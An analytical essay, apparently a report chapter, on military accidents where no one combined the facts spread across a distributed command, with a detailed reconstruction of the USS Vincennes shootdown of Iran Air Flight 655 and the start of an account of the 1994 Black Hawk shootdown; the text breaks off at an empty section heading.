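# Military accidents in which no one assessed the whole situation

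## Distributed command and the job of assessing the whole

Under distributed command, different people, units or systems are responsible for detecting an object, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, and firing. Most modern armed forces work this way. One risk is that a force may have all the facts that would prevent a mistaken attack without anyone combining them.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of an AWACS aircraft, a flying radar and control post, knew the Black Hawks were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots twice told the AWACS crew about radar contacts they could not identify, and nobody on the AWACS mentioned the helicopters, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of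 the US Congress. The helicopter crews could not hear the exchange because their radios were on another frequency.

Five other accidents raise the same problem. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries destroyed allied aircraft, and in 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on jets from its own aircraft carrier, and in 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. The problem is also relevant to agentic workflows, in which several language-model agents (AI programs that plan steps and use software tools) divide a task and pass results to one another and to people.

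### Why armed forces divide the work

Speed is an old argument for dividing the work, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) gives it prominence. Under this doctrine, the people closest to the fight make the tactical decisions so that the force can act before its enemy can respond. The air component commander, who runs the air side of a campaign, also delegates authority so that subordinate units can carry on when an enemy cuts their links to headquarters. The U.S. Air Force warns that subordinates with too little authority for the task may exceed their limits, and that too much may lead to "chaotic, uncoordinated operations". In January 2025 it still preferred central control from an air operations centre.

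The Air Force term Distributed Control is narrower than distributed command. It covers only the delegation of authority from one commander to another. It does not cover an AWACS crew directing fighters, which the Air Force calls battle management. Distributed command includes that crew and the equipment.

Specialisation and distance matter more in planned attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine, divides the work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. Intelligence analysts establish what a place is and what it does for the enemy. Other specialists match a weapon to it, and trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians. The units that will attack plan their missions in detail only after the commander approves a prioritised list. Some of these people may be in another country.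 NATO, for instance, has a targeting centre at RAF Molesworth in England that produces folders on individual targets.

Dividing the work also lets one office check another. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), intelligence staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Operations staff then validate the target by checking it against the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and by assessing the credibility of the sources. The United States told NATO that its own targets go through intelligence, operations and legal review. But if all the reviewers work from the same folder, an error in it can pass every review.

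American commanders may also ask agencies outside the command to vet a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve this for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may serve both civilian and military purposes, because vetting every target would strain the agencies. The agencies' answers clarify the risk but do not restrict the commander's authority to attack, so an agency with a well-founded objection cannot enforce it.

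The case for delegation therefore depends on how well the force shares information. *Distributed Judgment* (2026), a paper from the Mitchell Institute, a US airpower think tank, argues that decentralised decisions succeed where the force shares information tightly, and that military practice still falls short of this. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on coupling (how tightly the parts of a system depend on one another) and on campaigns such as the Battle of Britain. The historical examples are victories, so they don't show how often similar arrangements failed. But the condition is plausible, and the force did not meet it in April 1994, when the pilots made the decision without the information the AWACS crew had.

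### Tracks, identification and protected places

A track is a numbered record in a radar or command system that stands for one detected object. Operators attach a position, a speed and an identity to it, and other crews may see the same record on their own screens. Crews then refer to the object by its track number, which works as long as everyone uses that number for the same object.

IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment sends a coded query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and an airliner carries no secret military code. The Air, Land, Sea Application Center published *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* in 2002,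 after the Pentagon ordered stronger procedures for Mode 4, an encrypted military form of IFF.

Methods of positive identification include IFF, visual recognition and the analysis of electronic signals. NATO defines positive identification as reasonable certainty that something is a valid military objective, and divides it into function and location. A crew can locate a building correctly but still misjudge what it is used for. Before an engagement, American doctrine also requires combat identification, a characterisation of the object accurate enough to support a decision to fire.

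In air defence, authority over even a single track may be divided among several officers. An older Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on air and missile threats named separate authorities for identification, commitment and engagement. Roughly, one officer may label the track, another may send a fighter or assign a weapon to it, and a third may permit the shot. The later officers often receive the label without the evidence for it.

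Rules of engagement are orders on when crews may use force and what identification they need first. They always allow self-defence. The U.S. Air Force treats it as a right inherent in all such rules, though separate instructions determine whether it extends to the defence of others. NATO's targeting procedures do not limit self-defence either, and they do not apply to close combat. This exception is large because a crew that believes it is under attack can fire without most of the reviews a planned target receives, and has the least time to check whether the belief is true.

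A no-strike list records places that international law or the rules of engagement protect from attack, typically hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Staff are supposed to update the list continuously. It can protect a building only if someone has recorded the building's location and function correctly and someone checks the proposed target against the list.

Allies also disagree about when a listed place loses its protection. The NATO text permits an attack only if intelligence indicates that the enemy is using the place contrary to its protected function and that function has ceased, so a hospital that still treats patients stays protected. The United States entered a reservation in 2021, holding that military use removes the protection even when the original function continues. Under the US view, whoever combines the facts must therefore find out whether the enemy is using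 a hospital militarily, even after learning that it still treats patients.

### Authority to decide, authority to stop, and information

NATO uses the term target engagement authority for a commander's power to approve an attack. Commanders may delegate this authority further, depending on the type of target, the risk and the likely collateral damage. Authority to stop is a role's recognised power to halt an engagement. A radar operator who may tell the captain that a track looks wrong, but cannot stop the captain from firing, does not have authority to stop.

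In 1994 an Airborne Command Element aboard the AWACS had the power to halt an attack, but this was a poor safeguard because a senior commander in the same organisation did not know about it. The operation's director of air operations used the Element as his "eyes and ears", and the airspace order for the operation allowed it to stop fighters from engaging unknown or hostile aircraft. Yet the commander of the air component testified that the Element had no decision-making authority over such encounters. GAO found his statement inaccurate.

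The commander who approves a strike may not have all the information about the target. Under US doctrine, staff condense extensive target folders into briefs and worksheets covering the target itself, the forces needed, the expected collateral damage and the likely losses on the way to the target. A detail that an analyst leaves out of the brief may never reach the commander. For objects with a possible civilian use, NATO's standard is that decision-makers act in good faith on the information available to them at the time. A commander could meet that standard even if someone elsewhere in the force knew that the target was a school.

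Assessing the whole means combining the facts held by every role into one judgement on whether the action should go ahead. When there is time, doctrine provides for much of this. In NATO, the joint task force commander chairs a Target Validation Board, supported by intelligence, operations and legal staff. Because the board's judgement can become outdated, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns before the commander decides, especially if a long time has passed since validation. During execution, staff should check again that the target still matters, that its location is accurate, and that the attack will not endanger other friendly operations.

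Much less of this is possible when a target appears during the current day's operations. Different people may be finding, identifying, tracking and engaging it at the same time. An air defence crew may have only minutes and no board. The assessment then falls to whoever is present, and several people may each believe it is someone else's job.

### Five questions for each accident

To find out whether divided knowledge caused an accident, an investigator has to reconstruct what the person in each role knew. Five questions cover most of this reconstruction.

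1. Who held each decisive fact? A fact is decisive if a reasonable commander who knew it would have held fire, alone or together with other facts inside the force.
2. Who could stop the action? This takes recognised authority, and also a working channel to the people about to fire.
3. Whose job was it to combine the facts? The answer may be a named officer, a board or nobody.
4. What did each role assume about the others? A crew may take an order as proof that headquarters has checked the target, while headquarters expects the crew to look before it fires.
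5. Would one person with all the facts then available have stopped it?

The hardest question is the last one, whether a person with all the information then available would still have fired. If so, the explanation fails and the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a false belief that everyone shared. Information counts as available only if the crew could have collected it before they had to act. Time was probably not the obstacle in 1994, since officials of the operation told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the pilots had no need for haste. The same officials complained of poor mission discipline among F-15 pilots. This is a rival explanation, because an undisciplined pilot may fail to ask for information he could get with one radio call.

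### What investigation reports can and cannot show

Most of what the public knows about who knew what in these accidents comes from military investigations, and the purpose of an investigation affects what it contains. In 1994 the US Air Force had two kinds of inquiry. Safety investigators looked for causes to prevent another accident. They promised witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force restricted access to their findings. Accident investigators gathered evidence for claims, litigation and discipline, and more of their work reached the public. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Secretary of Defense ordered an accident investigation, and the safety investigation ended. The accident investigation produced a public report, but witnesses had less reason to be candid because they could now be disciplined.

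The accident board had 42 days to complete its work. GAO later interviewed more than 160 people and judged the board's investigation extensive and properly conducted, with no sign of improper command influence. But it also found errors in the board's report. The report did not discuss the pilots' duty to contact the Airborne Command Element about an unknown aircraft, and it repeated the air commander's mistaken testimony about the Element's authority, although the board had evidence to the contrary. The Department of Defense replied that these differences would not have altered the board president's conclusions. That may be true of his conclusions about the causes, but the errors do change the answer to the narrower question of who could have stopped the shooting.

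A service that investigates itself also has an interest in the result. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) examines a 1991 Gulf War incident in which US troops mistook two American soldiers for the enemy, killing one and wounding the other. An Army investigation cleared the officers. GAO found that investigation seriously flawed because the investigators had never tried to resolve inconsistent claims about warning shots and return fire. Outside reviewers also face limits. In the Black Hawk case, the Department of Defense refused to let GAO interview the officers who had run the disciplinary process, so GAO could not confirm whether anyone had improperly influenced its outcome.

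The gaps are wider when the victims are foreign civilians. *In Search of Answers*, a study by researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, analysed 228 US military investigations of alleged civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators had inspected the site in only 16 percent of the cases reviewed (The Intercept, 2020). They had interviewed military witnesses but almost entirely ignored survivors and relatives, according to The Nation's *The US Military's Long History of Killing Innocents*. Criticism of this kind led to a Cabinet-level commitment and a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm, which *Towards Accountability* (2024) discusses. Interviews with soldiers are the right source for what the force knew, but a poor guide to what the people on the ground could have told it.

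Officials also commonly redact names, equipment settings and rules of engagement, so a reader may learn that a crew broke a rule without learning what the rule was. Without names, the reader may not be able to tell whether two warnings came from the same person.

Hindsight is harder to correct for, because it comes from investigation itself. An investigator knows which track was the airliner and which building was the hospital, and can pick out the few relevant messages from thousands. During the event, the facts were spread among people in different rooms and mixed with false alarms and routine traffic, so they were harder to combine than they look in a report. Logs, recordings and messages from before the shot are therefore better evidence than later recollection. For each fact, it also matters whether the person who knew it had any reason at the time to think someone else needed it.

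## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes belonged to the same class as USS Gettysburg, the cruiser that fired on its own carrier's jets in 2024. The Vincennes's crew was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off, and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, although the ship's computers recorded that it was climbing.

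The main source on the shootdown is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation and signed his report 25 days after the shootdown. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements. The three officers agreed that Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, had acted reasonably on the information he was getting, but they disagreed about how much the errors in that information mattered.

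Fogarty had unusually good evidence on some points. The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which connects its radars, computers and missiles, recorded the airliner's position, altitude and IFF replies on tape, as well as most of the operators' button presses. But the ship did not record its internal voice circuits (Roberts 1992, *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*). Investigators could therefore establish what most consoles displayed, but had to rely on the crew's memories of what they told one another.

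### The gunboat fight and the combat information centre

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987. In April 1988, Iranian F-4 fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, during a battle with US ships. Iran moved at least one F-14 there in late June, and intelligence staff warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. Regional orders also required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 therefore started with this label, and someone on the ship had to find a reason to change it. Crist later ordered a correction to the rule.

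The surface fight began after the Vincennes's helicopter reported fire from Iranian small boats at about 06:15 GMT. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats at high speed and opened fire at 06:43. At 06:50, three minutes after the airliner took off, a round jammed in the Vincennes's forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room where the crew ran the battle.

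The Department of Defense removed most names from the report, so the crew appear mainly by role. Rogers and his tactical action officer, who directed the gunboat fight, were the only people aboard with authority to release weapons. An officer with the call sign Golf Whiskey sat beside Rogers and advised him on air defence, but also had to report the air and surface battles by radio to headquarters in Bahrain. A more junior anti-air warfare coordinator supervised the ship's own air defence consoles. Below him, an identification supervisor read the IFF replies and a tactical information coordinator kept the others informed about tracks.

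These people talked mainly on Net 15, a circuit that the ship's doctrine reserved for the captain and the main coordinators, but many other operators had connected to it that morning. The load degraded the circuit, and the crew had to switch between Net 15 and Net 16. Witnesses told Fogarty that it was difficult to get information across. Some operators also skipped the standard procedure of naming the person they were calling.

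The flight lasted about seven minutes. The ranges and altitudes below come from the ship's tapes.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded range and altitude | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | An operator labelled the new track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The system replaced track number 4474 with 4131 |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 |
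| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Golf Whiskey told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire and the radio warnings continued |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, reports of falling altitude began |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hit |

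### How the airliner became an F-14

Military and civilian aircraft both send IFF replies in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus that could send Mode II replies. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit. The ship's intelligence material associated Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s.

The identification supervisor was using a control box that worked separately from the ship's main IFF processing. The box accepted replies only from a small area, which the operator had to move by hand. According to Fogarty's analysis, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the box was still accepting replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The weather that morning had also created a duct, a layer of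 air near the sea that carries radio signals much further than usual. A Mode II reply from a military aircraft parked at the airfield could therefore have reached the ship and appeared on the box as if it came from the airliner. The supervisor announced Mode II-1100 and a possible F-14 to all stations.

Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the reply, so this remains a reconstruction. It fits the tapes well, because the main system, which matches each reply to a track, held only Mode III for the airliner. Fogarty also considered an Iranian C-130 transport whose code, Mode I-11, resembles Mode II-1100 on the display. The ship's radar did not detect the C-130 taking off until the missiles left the ship, almost four minutes after the F-14 report, so the C-130 could be the source only if it had already been transmitting on the ground.

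Within a minute, an operator had attached "F-14" to the track on the large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched, and Golf Whiskey had reported an inbound F-14 to headquarters. Several people also believed that the ship's signals intelligence section had identified the aircraft independently, but a member of the section denied making any such report. Fogarty still thought the section had probably raised the first alert, while Crist accepted only the identification supervisor's report as confirmed. Golf Whiskey even treated the lack of any contradiction from the section as evidence for the label. This is an assumed check, because people treated a single reading from one control box as if a second source had confirmed it.

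One man, the tactical information coordinator, tested the Mode II report by querying the aircraft again, and he got only a Mode III reply. This should have weakened the identification, but he stayed convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. In the last half-minute he was the main source of the reports that it was descending.

### The false descent

Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that the airliner was descending. Golf Whiskey passed this to Rogers without checking the small numerical display in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report.

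Besides stress, Fogarty suggested two explanations for the reported descent. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his display. Some details suggest that range was mistaken for altitude. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, the rate a listener would infer from hearing "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet when the numbers were miles. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. But without a recording of the circuit, nobody can confirm what he said.

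Several other crew members also remembered a descent, and some gave a figure of about 7,800 feet. The tapes show the aircraft at that altitude only about 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. At least some of these memories therefore seem to combine readings from before and after the missiles struck. Crowe also noted that three crew members who supported the coordinator's account may not have reached their conclusion independently.

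### The change of track number

Rogers preferred another explanation, that operators had looked up the wrong aircraft. The first part of his account is well documented. At 06:47 the Vincennes reported the airliner as track number 4474 over Link 11, the radio network through which ships shared their tracks. A minute later the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The computers on the Vincennes matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the network and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the south-east.

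An operator who remembered the old number and typed it in would therefore have called up a different aircraft. Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), drew on interviews with Rogers. It compared the recorded data with the crew's recollections and found support for this account. As Roberts summarises the argument, the second aircraft was a descending A-6 attack jet from the carrier USS Forrestal, and the crew saw its altitude instead of the airliner's. Rogers said that Fogarty's team had been briefed on this evidence, but the evidence does not appear in the final report, which says that no track crossover occurred on Link 11.

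The tapes show one operator on the Vincennes selecting track 4474 after its reassignment. He held it for five seconds at 06:52, and his display showed it 110 miles away. The system dropped the number 40 seconds later, so 4474 had probably disappeared before the first false reports reached Rogers at about 06:53:45. The distance is also evidence against a mix-up with 4474, because the tactical information coordinator reported the falling altitudes with ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, which were the airliner's.

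The identifier changed, and the old number came to refer to another aircraft. The mix-up might explain why a few operators thought they saw a descent at around 20 to 25 miles, a minute or two before Rogers fired. A confusion of range with altitude better fits the timing of the reports that reached him just before he fired. Dotterway's comparison also depends on memories that were demonstrably unreliable about the 7,800-foot reading.

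### "Possible COMAIR"

At about 06:51, an officer watched the aircraft rise slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and Golf Whiskey that it was "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft). Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The U.S. Department of Defense report does not mention anyone then checking whether the officer was right, and Crowe wrote that no one else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

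The officer was right and told the captain directly. But he raised it only as a possibility, without the IFF evidence that would have supported it, while others were stating as fact that the aircraft was hostile. The crew could have checked the aircraft's Mode III code and whether it was climbing in the three minutes that remained.

Other information in the room made a commercial flight seem less likely than it was. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule when the track first appeared, but it listed Flight 655 at 06:20, and the aircraft took off 27 minutes late. The large screens showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide at that point. The airliner was three to four miles from the centre, well inside the airway, but Rogers found this suspicious because the commercial flights he had seen kept to the middle.

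The failure to answer the radio was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The crew gave five warnings on a military frequency, which they did not expect commercial aircraft to answer, and four on the civilian distress frequency. Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with his climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The crew could not quickly ask the controllers, because US ships in the Gulf each had only one suitable civilian radio, which was set to the distress frequency and could take an hour to retune.

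### What USS Sides and headquarters knew

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles away and shared tracks with the Vincennes over Link 11. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had heard that the cruiser's crew considered the aircraft an F-14, but he judged it no threat because it was climbing and emitting no radar signals, and because he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. By his later account, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, he was astonished to hear Rogers say he intended to shoot. He then began to doubt himself and thought that Rogers "must know something I don't know."

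Two of Carlson's operators had more specific information. One read the aircraft's Mode III code and judged it to be an Iranian "haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service. The other remembered this judgement and said that he and a colleague had reported it to the frigate's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness said that at around 06:53 people in the Sides' combat information centre were getting excited and shouting about a commercial aircraft. Carlson said he learned of the identification only after the missiles had hit.

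The timing is uncertain. Fogarty's chronology puts the "haj" evaluation at about 06:51, early enough to matter, but that entry is based on the operators' recollection. The Naval Institute account puts the identification at almost the same moment as the launch. If Fogarty's time is right, the information took too long to get across one room to be of use on either ship.

The crew of the USS Sides broadcast a final warning on the civilian distress frequency at 06:53, addressing the aircraft by its position and its Mode III code in the 6700 series. An operator on the Vincennes was about to give his own warning when he heard another ship's challenge. But the message was meant to warn the pilot, and nobody on the Vincennes seems to have treated it as evidence of what kind of aircraft he was flying.

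Carlson could reach Rogers by radio but had no authority over him, because the Sides had come under the tactical control of the Vincennes at about 06:51. He never raised an objection, and he later accepted part of the blame for not pressing for a new evaluation. He told the investigators that properly processing the available information would have prevented the shootdown.

Headquarters was less able to correct the error. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the joint task force from a ship in Bahrain, could have refused permission to fire. But he could not see the track because his Link 11 receiver was out of order, and his staff had left the airline schedules in another office. He agreed to the engagement and told the Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. He relied on Golf Whiskey's report, so his approval was based on the same mistaken identification as the first.

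### Whether the errors decided the outcome

Crowe argued that several of the mistakes made no difference. If nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Rogers would have learned little from a correct IFF reading, because an attacker can send a civilian code or none. The Iranian F-4s that threatened US ships on 18 April had sent no IFF replies all day. An attacker might also fly in a civilian airway.

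He found the false report that the aircraft was descending "the most puzzling mistake", but thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The report came less than half a minute before the decision, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. In his view, Rogers could not change the decisive facts: the gunboat fight, the take-off from a military airfield, the aircraft's course toward the ship, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time. Rogers had learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired.

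Crist disagreed about the descent and thought Golf Whiskey's last report, of an aircraft diving rapidly at the ship, "may have been pivotal". Fogarty went further, writing in one of his opinions that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his ship's computers.

Crowe considers the errors one at a time, so his argument works better against the claim that any single error caused the shootdown than against the claim that the errors together did. If all of them had been corrected, Rogers would have known that a slow aircraft was climbing steadily inside an airway, with a civilian code and no military one, and that one of his officers thought it was an airliner. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

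Carlson's judgement is some evidence, though not proof, that another captain in Rogers' position would have held fire with the correct facts. Carlson believed the aircraft was an F-14 and still saw no reason to fire on it. However, the aircraft was crossing his ship's path instead of approaching head-on, and he was not in the middle of a gunfight.

### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked a Navy medical team to explain why witnesses disagreed with the tapes. Drawing on its advice, he wrote that the tactical information coordinator had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit what the coordinator expected. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment". In October 1988 five psychologists, on behalf of the American Psychological Association, told a House of Representatives panel that intense stress and complex technology had produced predictable failures of judgement.

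Rogers rejected this diagnosis and, according to Roberts, quoted a draft from the medical team that called it "highly implausible" that five or more people would share the same distortion. Dotterway also argued that investigators had given stress too much weight. In her analysis, the crew failed to distinguish two aircraft because the system lacked negative feedback, a mechanism that detects and corrects errors.

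The objection about five people is strong only if all five misread their displays independently. They were listening to the same circuits, the coordinator was repeating his warnings at every pause and eventually shouting them, and some of their recollections match the aircraft's fall after impact. One person's error, repeated over the circuits, could account for most of what they reported. Expectation also explains why the coordinator discounted his own Mode III reading, but not the original Mode II report, which Fogarty traced to the position of the box's listening area. Dotterway's point about feedback holds even if there was no second aircraft, since nobody checked the altitude before Rogers acted on it.

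### Crew organisation

Rogers had reorganised his team for the Gulf. He put the officer he trusted most on air defence beside him in the Golf Whiskey seat, leaving a less experienced officer as anti-air warfare coordinator. Crist concluded that this removed a check on information from the consoles below. The tactical information coordinator thought the less experienced officer was weak and took over much of his role.

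The tapes partly support that opinion. During the last two minutes the junior coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to authorise the missiles, and he selected the right weapon only after Rogers had turned the key. He was too occupied to question the misidentification, though his difficulties did not cause it. Golf Whiskey was busy updating headquarters on two battles, so the two officers best placed to compare the reports had little time to do so. Of all the explanations, this one best accounts for the failure to catch the false descent. Fogarty recommended strengthening the junior coordinator's position and relieving Golf Whiskey of the radio.

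### The displays

The large screens showed a track's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. An officer had to compare successive readings on a small numerical display to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers did not normally use his small display, and he had set his large screen to follow the gunboats. The listening area of the identification supervisor's control box did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected.

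Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but he recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the listening area follow the selected track. Crowe wanted a display showing whether a contact was ascending or descending. These recommendations imply that the design made both errors easier, but it did not make them inevitable, because Golf Whiskey could have checked the altitude with a glance.

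### The captain's conduct

The most hostile explanation is that Rogers was looking for a fight. Carlson connected the shootdown with an incident on 2 June, when the Vincennes closed on an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, Rogers ordered the Sides to take position behind the Iranian ship. Captain Robert Hattan, who commanded the Sides before Carlson, protested that this would inflame the situation, and headquarters told the Vincennes to back off. The crew of the Sides nicknamed the cruiser "Robocruiser". In his book *Storm Center* (1992), Rogers dated the incident to 14 June, which he later agreed was wrong, and presented himself as the cautious one.

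Carlson and later journalists also questioned the gunboat fight. The helicopter pilot testified that he had flown within two or three miles of the boats, despite orders to stay four miles away. At 06:39 Rogers asked for permission to fire and described the boats as closing. Crowe told Congress in 1992 that they had turned towards the Vincennes at 06:42, a minute after Rogers received permission. By then the cruiser had entered Iranian territorial waters. Fogarty recorded the entry in his full report, but the unclassified version omitted it. In July 1992 John Barry of Newsweek and Roger Charles, a retired Marine officer, accused the Navy of covering up the conduct of "an overeager captain".

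Rogers replied that he had gone north to bring his helicopter back under his ship's air defences. According to the Naval Institute account, this is doubtful because the helicopter could fly three times as fast as the ship and the ship's missiles already protected it. The rules of engagement allowed pursuit into territorial waters if a hostile force still posed an imminent threat, but the timing of the boats' turn makes that threat harder to establish.

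If the allegations are right, they explain why the Vincennes was in a gunfight close to an airway, which left its captain little attention for the aircraft. They do not explain the Mode II reply or the false descent. Rogers also held fire at 20 miles, the distance at which he had said he would shoot, because his crew had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. An officer determined to shoot down an aircraft could have fired about a minute and a half earlier than he did. Given what his advisers were telling him, his conduct in the surface fight looks more open to criticism than his restraint in the air engagement.

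### One commander with divided information

Command was fairly unified on 3 July. Rogers had authority over his own weapons, tactical control of both frigates and a working line to the admiral, and he made the decision himself. No other commander gave him conflicting orders. This was still distributed command, because different people detected, identified and evaluated the aircraft before he decided to fire. The weakness was in how information reached him.

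Some of that information was split among different people. Two operators on the Sides recognised the flight, but Rogers did not know this. The tactical information coordinator had a Mode III reply that contradicted the F-14 label, and there is no sign that he told anyone it was a reason for doubt. However, anyone who selected the track, including Golf Whiskey, could read the altitude, and the crew failed to look.

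Golf Whiskey was responsible for assessing the whole air-defence situation. Rogers expected him to evaluate the reports from the consoles and recommend what to do. Golf Whiskey told investigators that he had relied on people he had worked with and had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers relied on Golf Whiskey in the same way. Having one commander did not protect against error here, because there was no further check to stop a false report that Golf Whiskey had missed.

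Crowe thought the false report that the plane was descending had probably not changed the outcome, but he still recommended a second check. He wanted Golf Whiskey or the junior coordinator to confirm or reject important reports, particularly ones that changed the situation just as the captain was about to fire.

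## The Black Hawk shootdown over northern Iraq, 1994

The F-15s and Black Hawks that met over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994 belonged to the same operation, and the same AWACS crew controlled both. The United States and its allies had begun the operation, Provide Comfort, in April 1991 to protect Iraq's Kurds from the Iraqi army. They barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel and sent fighters to patrol this no-fly zone.

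The helicopters carried American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. They had set out from Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq, where the Military Coordination Center dealt with Kurdish leaders and aid agencies. The trip was meant to introduce the Center's new commander to UN and Kurdish representatives in Irbil and another town. The Center's Black Hawks usually stayed close to the Turkish border, but Irbil was much deeper in the no-fly zone.

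### Separate plans for fighters and helicopters

The Combined Task Force at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey was in charge of both the fighters and the helicopters, but separate staffs planned their flights. The air component ran the fighters and had tactical control of the helicopters, while the Military Coordination Center decided where the helicopters went. Both chains of command led up to the task force commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, and no one below him was in charge of both.

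The commander of the ground troops had been a lower-level link between the helicopters and the fighters, responsible for fitting helicopter flights into the daily flying programme. He left with most of his troops in September 1991. According to Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, nobody updated the operations plan after he left, and the task force's operations officer did not know that he was responsible for coordinating the helicopters with the fighters.

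The Center sent the air component a weekly schedule, but it was too incomplete for planning. Daily situation reports had more recent information, but they arrived too late for the next day's orders, and the staffs had no procedure for getting them to the air component. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. These details come from *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey. Major General James Andrus, the president of the accident investigation board, found that neither headquarters staff had asked for or received timely details of the helicopters' flights. The staffs knew that helicopters regularly flew in Iraq, but they did not find out the times and places and pass them on to the fighter pilots.

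The daily air tasking order listed flying times, radio frequencies and IFF codes, but the entry for the helicopters' flying times was only "as required". The F-15 squadron copied the order onto a flow sheet that pilots kept on their knees in the cockpit, and left out the helicopter line because it contained nothing useful to them.

The F-16 pilots had better information. The head of their squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedule, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a Black Hawk. Pilkington flew with the F-16s, saw the schedule at their briefings and assumed that every squadron received it. He also travelled as a passenger in the Black Hawks and had the impression that the AWACS crews were following them closely. He assumed these checks were working because of his own experience, which happened to be unrepresentative.

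Under the airspace control order, the F-15s were also supposed to be the first coalition aircraft in the no-fly zone each day, so that they could search it for Iraqi aircraft before others entered. Leveson and colleagues write that headquarters had officially exempted the helicopters from this rule because they flew to Zakhu so often, but had not told the fighter pilots. Eflein does not mention an official exemption, and writes that the helicopter crews did not know the rule applied to them. On either account, an F-15 pilot who trusted his orders had reason to think any aircraft he met was not friendly.

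### IFF codes and radio frequencies

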